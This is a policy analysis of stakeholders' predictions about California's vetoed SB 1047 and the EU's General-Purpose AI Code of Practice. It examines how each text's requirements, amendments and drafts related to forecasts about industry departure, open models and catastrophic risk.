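# Would Better Forecasting Have Changed Frontier AI Laws? California's SB 1047 and the EU Code of Practice

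## The two measures and what a consequence forecast is

In 2024 and 2025, California and the European Union each worked on rules for frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which both houses of the state legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) in July 2025. The Code is voluntary and gives AI companies one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In both places, opponents of strict rules predicted that the rules would drive companies and products away, while supporters predicted that a catastrophe would be more likely without them. Judging these predictions requires knowing what each text would have made companies do, and the two texts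 differ a good deal.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model, by training it on additional data, also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

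From January 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated the two operation counts every year. It could not have altered the dollar amounts, which would have changed only with inflation. A start-up that spent less than those amounts on computation would therefore have been exempt from the developer duties whatever the agency did, which matters for any prediction about small firms.

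Most of the duties referred to "critical harm", which the bill defined as one of four things that a model causes or "materially enables":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
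- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, or harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially. It did not specify how many casualties qualified as "mass casualties".

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training, the model, and every copy or modified version under the developer's control. This did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use, and when it would shut the model down. It had to publish a redacted version of the protocol and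 give the state Attorney General the full version on request.

Before releasing a model, a developer had to carry out a further assessment and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer could not release the model, or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

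The bill also required each developer, from January 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report. A chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request each counted as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Companies that ran very large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. The bill also protected whistleblowers and set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations.

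The Attorney General was the bill's main enforcer and could sue for damages, punitive damages and court orders. Where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could also seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computation, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. The bill's text therefore told a company most of the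 paperwork it had to do but not how much safety work would be enough, so anyone estimating the compliance cost (what companies would spend to meet the bill's requirements) had to guess at that part.

The bill's text also changed before it reached the governor. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show that, before the August 2024 amendments, developers had to certify their compliance to a new Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury, and audits would not begin until 2028. The amendments removed the division and the perjury clause and moved the start of audits to 2026. They also changed the test for release from an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause critical harm to an unreasonable risk that it "will". A forecast made in June that perjury charges would frighten engineers out of the state therefore no longer applied to the bill the governor received.

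### What the AI Act requires and what the Code adds

The AI Act is binding law, and its duties for general-purpose AI models would have taken effect in August 2025 with or without the Code. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, describes such a model as one that shows significant generality and can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that places the model on the EU market. The European Commission notes that they apply wherever in the world that company is established.

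The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four main duties for every provider. It must keep technical documentation of the model, including how the model was trained and tested, and give this to regulators on request. It must supply information to companies that want to build the model into their own products. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

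Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The full definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, as well as significant effects on the EU market due to a model's reach. The risk must also be able to spread through products that others build on the model.

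The Act presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the current text in EduVerse's *General-purpose AI models*. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and there is no minimum cost. The Commission can amend the threshold and can also place a model below it in the class on other grounds, such as its tested capabilities or number of users.

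Providers of these models must also evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* adds that they must notify the Commission that they have such a model. Much of this resembles SB 1047, but these articles lack a yearly outside audit and a flat ban on release above some level of risk.

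The Act states such duties in a few lines each, and the Code gives the details. Of the Code's three chapters, those on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the safety and security chapter applies only to the few that make the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Code is voluntary, and *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) stresses that the drafters did not intend it to create new obligations or extend existing ones.

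Signing the Code gives a provider an easier way to prove compliance. Signatories may rely on it to demonstrate that they meet the Act's duties, and the European Commission promises in its *General FAQ* to focus enforcement on whether they follow it. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit for that chapter. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties, but it must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. Signing doesn't give a provider immunity. Under the Act, regulators will presume compliance only if a provider follows a harmonised European standard, a formal technical standard that is to replace the Code once it exists.

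A company that refused to sign the Code would still be subject to the AI Act, so anyone forecasting that the Code will deprive Europe of some product has to separate the Code's effect from the Act's. Critics and defenders of the Code often had the Act in mind too.

### Chronology

The early California dates come from FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) records the Assembly's vote.

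- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduced SB 1047.
- 21 May 2024: the State Senate passed a first version.
- 1 August 2024: the AI Act entered into force, with its parts to apply in stages, as the European Commission describes.
- 28 August 2024: the Assembly passed the amended SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16.
- 29 August 2024: the Senate passed the final text.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoed the bill.
- May 2025: the original due date for the Code, which Verdict, a business news site, reported that the Commission had missed.
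- 10 July 2025: the Commission published the Code, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, three weeks after that last date, though providers had two more years to comply for models already on the market.

### What a consequence forecast is

A conditional forecast is a probability for some outcome on the assumption that a stated event occurs: the chance of rain tomorrow if the wind turns west, or the chance that a company moves its headquarters if a governor signs a bill. A consequence forecast is a prediction of what a law will change, and it takes two conditional forecasts to make one. The forecaster estimates the chance of the outcome with the law and the chance of the same outcome without it, and subtracts:

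effect of the law = P(outcome, if the law is adopted) − P(outcome, if it is not)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks a certain AI company has a 12 percent chance of leaving California within three years if the governor signs the bill and a 9 percent chance if the governor vetoes it. The consequence forecast is the difference, 3 percentage points. In a debate, people would quote the 12 percent, but most of that is the chance that the company would leave anyway, for reasons such as taxes or rents. When the outcome is an amount, such as jobs or dollars of investment, the consequence forecast is the difference between the expected amounts.

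The subtraction isolates the law's effect only if the two worlds are the same up to the moment of decision. Legislators are more likely to pass a safety bill after a serious accident, and an accident may be a sign that more are coming. A forecaster could therefore give a higher probability of disaster "if California regulates AI" than if it doesn't, which would make the law look like a cause of disasters. Forecasters can avoid this error by specifying that Newsom either signs or vetoes this exact text on 29 September 2024, and that everything before that day is the same in both cases.

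Forecasting what would happen without the law takes as much care as forecasting what would happen with it. A year after the 2024 veto of SB 1047, California adopted a narrower law on frontier models, SB 53. A forecaster who took "no SB 1047" to mean "no regulation" would therefore have exaggerated what the bill could change, for better or worse.

Forecasts of AI capabilities and forecasts of whether a bill will pass are often mistaken for consequence forecasts. A capability forecast might estimate how soon a model will be able to help a novice make a biological weapon. That bears heavily on how much a safety law might be worth, but two people can agree on the estimate and still disagree about whether audits and shutdown plans would reduce the danger. Similarly, someone can correctly predict a veto from the governor's record and his donors without having a view on what the bill would have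 done. SB 1047 would also have required developers to assess in annual statements what critical harms a model might cause, but these forecasts would not have estimated the law's own effects.

Most claims in the two debates were less definite than this. The warning that "companies will leave", common in the argument over SB 1047, cannot be scored without a resolution criterion, a written test that settles whether the forecast came true. The criterion would have to specify which companies count. The bill's duties fell on developers above the cost thresholds, so a small start-up's departure would count against the bill only through some indirect route, such as fear of later rules. The criterion would also have to define leaving. The bill's definition of a developer did not depend on where the company had its offices, so a firm that moved to Texas but still offered its model in California could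 not assume that it had escaped the bill. In Europe, leaving would more naturally mean keeping a model off the market. The warning also lacks a number, a date and a comparison.

A version of the warning that someone could score might say how many percentage points more likely it is that at least one of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI will have moved its headquarters out of California by the end of 2027 if Newsom signs SB 1047 than if he vetoes it. The main office address in each company's official filings would show whether it had moved. This question would miss a company that kept its address in San Francisco but opened its next three laboratories elsewhere, which may be closer to what the person who gave the warning feared. A fair test would probably need several such questions.

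Predictions of catastrophe have the same gaps, although the bill's wording helps a little. A panel could rule on whether cyberattacks on infrastructure caused "at least $500 million of damage." But "mass casualties" needs a figure, and people could argue for years over whether a model "materially enabled" an attack.

Even if a pair of forecasts is well written, only the one for the decision actually made can be scored. Once the governor had vetoed SB 1047, no later event could show whether a forecast that began "if he signs" was right. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened under the other decision. Here, the counterfactuals are California with SB 1047 and Europe without the Code. Any estimate of what either decision changed has to infer the counterfactual, for example from other jurisdictions or from what the same companies did under similar rules.

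## What was predicted about SB 1047 and why it was vetoed

Most public predictions about SB 1047 date from August 2024, when opponents and supporters published open letters and op-eds aimed at the Assembly and then at the governor. Wiener announced a large set of amendments on 15 August, so a warning from 6 August was about a different text from the one Newsom vetoed.

### What opponents predicted

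Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, worried most about the bill's effect on open models, which anyone can download and modify. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) predicted that developers would "pull back and act defensively" because they would be held responsible for other people's misuse of their models. She expected the required shutdown mechanism to make programmers reluctant to build on a model that someone else could delete. She also expected universities to lose access to the open models they rely on for teaching and research.

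Someone could have checked some of Li's predictions afterwards, for instance by counting how many companies still released their models openly, but she gave no size or date for any of the effects. Her account of the shutdown mechanism also does not match the bill sent to the governor, which only required developers to be able to shut down copies they controlled. In an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told her that her account of the liability rule did not match his understanding of the bill either.

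Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener a day after Li's article appeared (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She expected developers to stop releasing open models for much the same reasons. She also saw "a real risk that companies will decide to incorporate in other jurisdictions" or keep their models out of California. She cited Meta as a precedent because it had just decided not to release an advanced model in Europe. That example supports her warning about withholding models better than her warning about incorporating elsewhere, since withholding a product from a foreign market is a much smaller step than leaving the state where most of a company's engineers live. Lofgren and seven other California Democrats wrote to Newsom on 15 August to oppose the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against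 it the next day.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, made the most detailed predictions. In a letter of 2 August, its chief legal officer predicted that the number of models covered by the bill would "likely at least triple within the year". He called it "a virtual certainty" that the bill's thresholds would soon cover many start-ups. He reported that at least three existing models had been trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none 16 months earlier. He also said that training computation was growing about fourfold a year.

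This prediction gives a number and a date, so anyone could check it by counting models, whether or not the bill became law. However, the firm used the wrong threshold, 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied to fine-tuning. A new model had to pass 10^26. The $100 million minimum also weakens the longer-range forecast about start-ups. If computation becomes cheaper, a model trained with 10^26 operations will eventually cost less than $100 million and fall outside the bill. Andreessen Horowitz replied that many start-ups had already raised more than $100 million, but a start-up can raise that much without spending $100 million on computation for one model.

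The firm also thought it likely that developers would build their products outside California. It noted that Tesla and HP had moved their headquarters to Texas and that Apple was building a large campus in North Carolina. All of these moves came before SB 1047, so they help to estimate how many technology companies would leave or expand elsewhere without the bill. A forecast of the bill's effects has to subtract that number.

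Andreessen Horowitz and Wiener disagreed about whether a developer could legally avoid the bill by leaving California. Andreessen Horowitz argued that it could, because courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders. Wiener maintained that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its offices. If he was right, a company could escape the bill only by giving up its Californian customers, so it had little reason to move its staff. A serious forecast of an exodus would have needed a probability for how the courts would rule, and neither side offered one.

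OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August, six days after the amendments. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, predicted that SB 1047 would "slow the pace of innovation" and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He gave no number or date and barely explained how the bill would have these effects. To support the prediction about departures, he quoted Lofgren, who had written before the amendments. Most of his letter argued that Congress should regulate frontier models, because state agencies lacked the necessary expertise in national security and differing state laws would hold companies back. Meta had similarly told Wiener that the bill threatened to make the state unfavorable to developing and deploying AI, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

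Other opponents predicted that the bill would achieve nothing. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical", because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. That was true of the models of the time, but it is weak evidence about the more capable models that worried the bill's supporters.

### The Encina study

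Only one of the opponents' documents, Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), was presented as an economic analysis. It is dated 12 August, three days before the amendments. The consultancy concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or move out of state because of the bill.

Encina Advisors did not estimate how likely this was, how many companies or jobs would go, or when. It wrote that the industry was so young that quantifying the loss was difficult. Most of its figures describe how much California had:

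- $27.4 billion of investment in Bay Area AI start-ups in 2023, which was 52.6 percent of the world total;
- 111,259 jobs in "one AI-related industry", with $24.0 billion in wages and about $1.86 billion in state income tax;
- $17.6 billion in state capital gains taxes in 2023.

Only the first figure concerns AI companies specifically. The job figure covers a federal statistical category for research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, excluding nanotechnology and biotechnology. Encina Advisors chose this category because it includes companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would also include a laboratory working on new alloys. The capital gains figure covers the whole state economy, and the consultancy acknowledged that AI companies had produced "just a portion" of it. Encina also described the rise from $7.6 billion ten years earlier as a 32 percent increase,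 but the correct figure is about 132 percent.

The study's figures are compatible with losing no income tax and with losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a tenth of the $1.86 billion in income tax comes from AI jobs, and that the bill raises the chance of each job leaving by 5 percentage points. The expected loss is then $9.3 million a year. If half the tax comes from AI jobs and the bill raises the chance by 40 points, the expected loss is $372 million a year.

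Encina Advisors had thin evidence that companies would leave. For start-ups, it relied on a question-and-answer article from Andreessen Horowitz, which raised the question of whether researchers' salaries and the cost of data would count towards the $100 million threshold. The final bill excluded both, counting only the cost of computation at average cloud prices. For larger companies, Encina cited research showing that certain prompts could defeat the safeguards of various models, including ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. It argued that developers might therefore be unable to affirm that their models posed no unreasonable risk. This was a more serious worry, since the bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed such a risk.

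In the body of the study, however, the consultancy wrote only that relocation "could be attractive" and that California "could lose out" on tax revenue. The confident "will" appears only in the summary of key findings. The study contains no survey of companies and no comparison with what they did after earlier Californian laws.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of business groups against the bill, publicised the findings in a CalChamber Alert article, *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*. The article repeated the 32 percent error and presented the totals as a "glimpse at the potential fallout". It quotes a statement Pelosi made on 16 August, so it appeared after the amendments, but it does not mention them. A legislator who read only the article could easily have mistaken 111,259 for the number of jobs at risk.

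### What supporters predicted

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on the same day that OpenAI wrote to Wiener. Amodei reported that the company's work with specialists in biological and cyber defence pointed to the potential for serious misuse of AI "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years" (Anthropic, 2024). Counted from the date of the letter, that is between August 2025 and August 2027.

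This was the only date for serious danger that any of the bill's prominent supporters gave in these documents, and the wording makes it hard to score. Because of "perhaps" and "as little as", the forecast would not be proved wrong if nothing had happened by the end of 2027. It also concerned the potential for misuse, which a company might detect in tests years before anyone was hurt. The forecast was about AI and did not depend on whether the bill became law.

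Anthropic separately described how the bill might help. The bill would require companies to adopt a safety protocol and be honest with the public about it, while at the time nothing stopped them from making misleading statements. A company's liability after a disaster would depend partly on the quality of its protocol, which would give the company a reason to write a good one. Companies would also have more reason to invest in the science of reducing risk.

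Amodei also worried that state guidance and mandatory audits might together produce rigid rules, that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and that companies would have too little time to report incidents. Overall, he thought the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but added that Anthropic was "not certain of this".

Of all the letters and articles, Amodei's letter came closest to forecasting the bill's consequences, since he weighed its benefits against its costs. But "likely" could mean 55 percent or 90 percent, and he did not estimate how much the bill would reduce the risk. His view that the burden was "feasible" for companies like Anthropic carries some weight because the bill would have applied to his company. But Anthropic already had a safety policy similar to the one the bill required, and a competitor without one would have had more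 to do.

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, answered Li in an op-ed that Wiener's office had helped to arrange. In *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) predicted that the bill would not hamper start-ups or smaller companies, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. He also expected it to "bolster public confidence in AI development". He conceded that developers of open models much more advanced than those of 2024 would find compliance demanding.

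Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that award with him, called the risks "very real" and the bill "very sensible", without giving a number or a date. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto a "dangerous gamble" and warned that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly", but gave no odds. Both statements appear in the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. In it, Wiener predicted that "we are all less safe as a result" of the veto, but nobody specified how to measure that effect.

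Supporters were equally imprecise about costs. In *Setting the Record Straight*, written for Encode Justice, another sponsor, Sunny Gandhi called the estimated cost of compliance "relatively low" but gave no figure. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill's requirements "not onerous". Gandhi also quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley expert on regional economies, who did not expect reasonable regulation with a small compliance burden to make Silicon Valley disappear. Her view would not have persuaded opponents, who did not think the burden would be small.

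Wiener gave his fullest reply to the predicted exodus in his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He called the prediction a "tired argument" that the technology industry had also made about California's data privacy law, "with that fear never materializing".

A failed prediction from the same industry about the same state is relevant evidence, and opponents should have answered it, but it is only one case. The privacy law governs how companies handle personal data, while SB 1047 could have stopped a company from releasing its main product. Wiener also cited no figures on how many companies left, or never started, after the privacy law took effect. His other argument, that a company could not escape the bill by moving its offices, did not depend on the comparison.

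### Which predictions the amendments answered

Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists Wiener's changes and the concern behind many of them. Several of the changes closely matched specific predictions. Andreessen Horowitz had warned that executives would face prosecution if they left some dire possibility out of a sworn statement about risk, and that fear of prosecution would have a "chilling effect" on developers. The amendments removed the penalty of perjury. The firm had also warned that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would have to comply. The amendments exempted fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million.

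Other amendments addressed objections to the bill's enforcement and vagueness. The Attorney General could now seek civil penalties only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, which addressed much of Anthropic's earlier complaint. Developers had to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American liability law, rather than provide "reasonable assurance". The amendments also clarified that a developer was responsible for a critical harm only if its model had caused or materially enabled it.

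Some concerns remained, including that a state agency could still change the computation thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that many critics still expected damage to open models, while Wiener pointed to the $10 million minimum and the limits on what developers had to control.

| Who made the prediction | What they expected | How it would happen | Number or date | Related amendment of 15 August |
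|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Covered models at least triple; many start-ups covered | Growth in training computation | "Within the year" for the tripling; "soon" for start-ups | $10 million minimum for fine-tuning |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Developers hold back | Executives fear perjury charges | None | Perjury penalty removed |
| Li | Open-source and academic work suffers | Liability for misuse; shutdown mechanism | None | "Materially enabled" test clarified |
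| Encina Advisors | Much of the industry closes or leaves | Uncertainty about liability | None | "Reasonable care" standard |
| OpenAI | Slower innovation; engineers leave | Differing state laws | None | None (written afterwards) |
| Anthropic | Potential for serious misuse | Growing biological and cyber capabilities | Perhaps 1–3 years | None (written afterwards) |
| Bengio | No harm to start-ups; more public confidence | High cost threshold; binding duties | None | $10 million minimum for fine-tuning |
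| Office of Senator Scott Wiener | No exodus | Bill covers all who do business in California | None | None (written afterwards) |

Anyone who thought that any state regulation of frontier models would drive companies away had no reason to change their mind after the 15 August amendments. Anthropic did change its public position, from supporting the bill only if it was amended to cautiously favouring it. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged on 19 August that the bill had improved but still found "substantial problems" in its basic design. The business coalition still argued, in a 23 August letter published by CCIA (2024), that the bill's impact would go "far beyond 'Big Tech'". None of these opponents had given a probability in July, so nobody could tell how much the amendments had changed their views.

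Two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) argued that opponents had misdescribed the required level of confidence in a model's safety, the meaning of perjury, the shutdown duty and the range of developers covered. Several of the predictions depended on these points. Correcting a prediction about a clause that had been removed from the bill, or was never in it, required rereading the text, not better forecasting.

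### The veto message

Newsom (2024) accepted much of the supporters' case. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that safety protocols "must be adopted". He disagreed with NetChoice about the danger, rejecting the view that there was no problem to solve. He also disagreed with OpenAI about leaving the matter to Washington, because he thought California might well have to act alone if Congress did not. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found these views hard to reconcile with a veto, since the bill's main effect would have been to make companies write, publish and follow safety protocols.

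Newsom's reasons included two predictions. One was that the bill, by covering only the largest and most expensive models, could give the public "a false sense of security". This is a consequence forecast, because it concerns what people would believe if the bill became law. It is close to Bengio's prediction that the bill would increase public confidence. If the bill had passed into law, a survey might have shown that confidence rose, as both men expected. They disagreed about whether that confidence would be justified, and settling that would require measuring how much safer the bill had made people. Newsom did not say how he would judge it.

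He also predicted that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. This forecast about AI capabilities has no date, doesn't specify the kind of model or danger, and includes the word "may", so hardly any outcome could refute it. If correct, it was a reason to extend the bill to smaller models. Yet Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems, and might curtail innovation. In his response to the veto, Wiener objected that Newsom had found the bill both too weak and too strong.

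The two complaints are compatible, since a law aimed at the wrong models could impose costs without preventing much harm. But to show that SB 1047 was such a law, Newsom needed evidence that small models were about as likely as large ones to enable mass casualties or attacks on infrastructure, and he cited none. As alternative tests, he wanted the law to consider whether a system worked in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. These tests are sensible for software in a hospital or a bank, but a general chatbot that helped someone make a biological weapon might meet none of them.

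Newsom's most quoted objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), a press release from the same day, suggests he meant a scientific study of frontier models, their capabilities and their risks. Such a study would forecast how dangerous AI was likely to become. That would help a governor decide how urgently to act, but he would still not know whether audits and safety protocols would reduce the danger, or what they would cost. Newsom did not ask for a similar study of the bill's effect on innovation.

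Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had opposed the bill, quoted the governor's phrase with approval in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* and praised the call for regulation based on evidence.

In the weeks before the veto, Newsom's public remarks instead emphasized California's competitiveness. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said on 17 September at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He warned that signing the wrong bills over a few years could have "a profound impact" on the state's competitiveness. The law firm Covington reported that he was particularly concerned about a chilling effect on the open-source community.

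The veto message included little of this. Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and mentioned the risk of curtailing innovation, but he did not predict that any company would leave or mention open-source models. The figure of 32 also appears in the Encina study, where it refers to a *Forbes* list of promising private companies. Because the list covers only private companies, it leaves out Google and Meta, which the bill was much more likely to affect than most of the companies listed.

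At Dreamforce, Newsom said that he was weighing which risks were "demonstrable" and which were hypothetical. He used the word again in his veto message, where he praised federal work to guard against "demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase from Lofgren's letter of 7 August. He did not say whether a risk counts as demonstrable only after it has caused harm or whether laboratory tests are enough. Requiring harm first would conflict with his promise not to wait for a catastrophe. If laboratory tests are enough, Anthropic had offered him some evidence of that kind.

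Newsom was frank about finding the decision difficult. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), he had listened backstage at a conference while two leaders in the field argued for and against signing. He said SB 1047 was the kind of bill "where it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive that person had been. He may have been at least partly joking. Critics of the veto blamed the technology industry's influence.

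When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, would help the state develop "workable guardrails", starting with the trajectory analysis he had found missing. Eight weeks earlier, Li had publicly predicted that SB 1047 would harm the country's AI research. Newsom set no deadline for the analysis and did not say what finding would persuade him to sign a similar bill.

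## What was predicted about the EU Code and how its drafts changed

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would begin on 2 August 2025 whatever the experts drafting the EU Code wrote, so they could not decide whether Europe would have rules, as Newsom could decide whether California would have a law on frontier models. If they failed to finish in time, the Commission's AI Office could set the detailed rules itself, as Laura Caroli, a former adviser on the Act in the European Parliament, explained in CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2025). A prediction of harm could therefore change the Code's wording or delay it, but to stop the rules themselves, opponents had to persuade EU legislators to amend the Act.

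### The drafting process

The AI Office, which oversees the Act's rules on these models, chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs from outside the Commission. Its criteria included having no financial interests at stake. Bengio, who had defended California's SB 1047, chaired the working group on technical safety measures. Three other groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, and companies' internal governance.

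Nearly 1,000 participants joined the process. The chairs wrote each draft, invited written comments, and revised it. They also held workshops for the companies that make the models. Some critics called this privileged access. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) gives the date of the first draft, and the European Commission (2025) gives the dates of the next two.

| Text | Published | Written comments received | Performance indicators |
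|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 354 | Planned |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 336 | Included |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Due by 30 March 2025 | Dropped |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | – | None |

CCIA, the technology trade association that had published a business coalition's letter against SB 1047, thought this schedule was far too fast. *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2024), a post on its Disruptive Competition Project blog, complained that participants had ten days to comment on the first draft and would have to read the second over the holidays. It predicted that unless the process improved, the Code would be unclear and companies would be reluctant to sign it. The law firm Slaughter and May (2025) noted that the third draft was due in mid-February. The schedule slipped, and the final text came ten weeks after its deadline of 2 May.

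CCIA also objected that developers of general-purpose models made up only 4 percent of the participants. Caroli put industry as a whole at roughly 20 percent, including smaller companies that build products on other firms' models. She warned that if the drafters worked "against" industry, the Code would have no legitimacy, because no company had to sign it.

The second draft is the best record of how predictions changed the text, because the chairs explained many of their revisions in it. Under the first draft, the safety report that a company sent to the AI Office had to be the same one it used for its own decisions. Some respondents found this onerous and expected it to distort those decisions. For example, company lawyers might insist on approving any research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The chairs removed the requirement. The prediction had no number or probability,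 but it described how a specific clause could make companies less safe, so the drafters knew what to fix.

### Outside assessment of models

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" for models with systemic risk. The testers could come from the AI Office or other organisations. The chairs had not yet decided who would be qualified, or when outside testing would be unnecessary.

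CCIA replied that EU legislators had already rejected mandatory third-party assessment when they negotiated the Act. It also expected a bottleneck, because very few outside organisations could carry out the assessments in time. Model providers told the chairs that they feared "a de facto pre-approval regime", in which they would in practice need permission to release a model. Other participants wanted stricter testing than the first draft required.

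The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) narrowed the duty to use outside assessors before release. The duty now covered only risks for which a provider could not show that its model was no more dangerous than models already on the EU market, and risks that the provider lacked the expertise or information to assess itself. If a provider searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could use its own staff and explain why. It could also disagree with outside assessors' conclusions, as long as it recorded the disagreement.

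Companies could overrule their assessors and so did not need their permission, which largely answered the fear of pre-approval. The duty would apply in full unless a company couldn't find an assessor, so the chairs didn't have to decide whether CCIA was right to predict a bottleneck.

The industry still wanted outside assessment to be optional. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, predicted that mandatory assessment would use up limited resources for managing risk and create legal uncertainty "that could impact innovation". By contrast, the think tank interface (2025) predicted that stringent third-party assessments would protect citizens' rights and provide the assurance needed "to foster European AI innovation". Caroli noted that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also favoured mandatory assessment.

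Both predictions about innovation could be right. Assessments might delay the release of new models in Europe while making European businesses more willing to buy them. Neither side proposed any measurements, and a test would need at least two, such as the gap between a model's American and European release dates and the share of European firms that use such models.

The final text requires independent outside evaluation. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, signatories are exempt only if their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or they cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The industry therefore failed to make outside evaluation optional but kept exemptions much like those it had won in the second draft.

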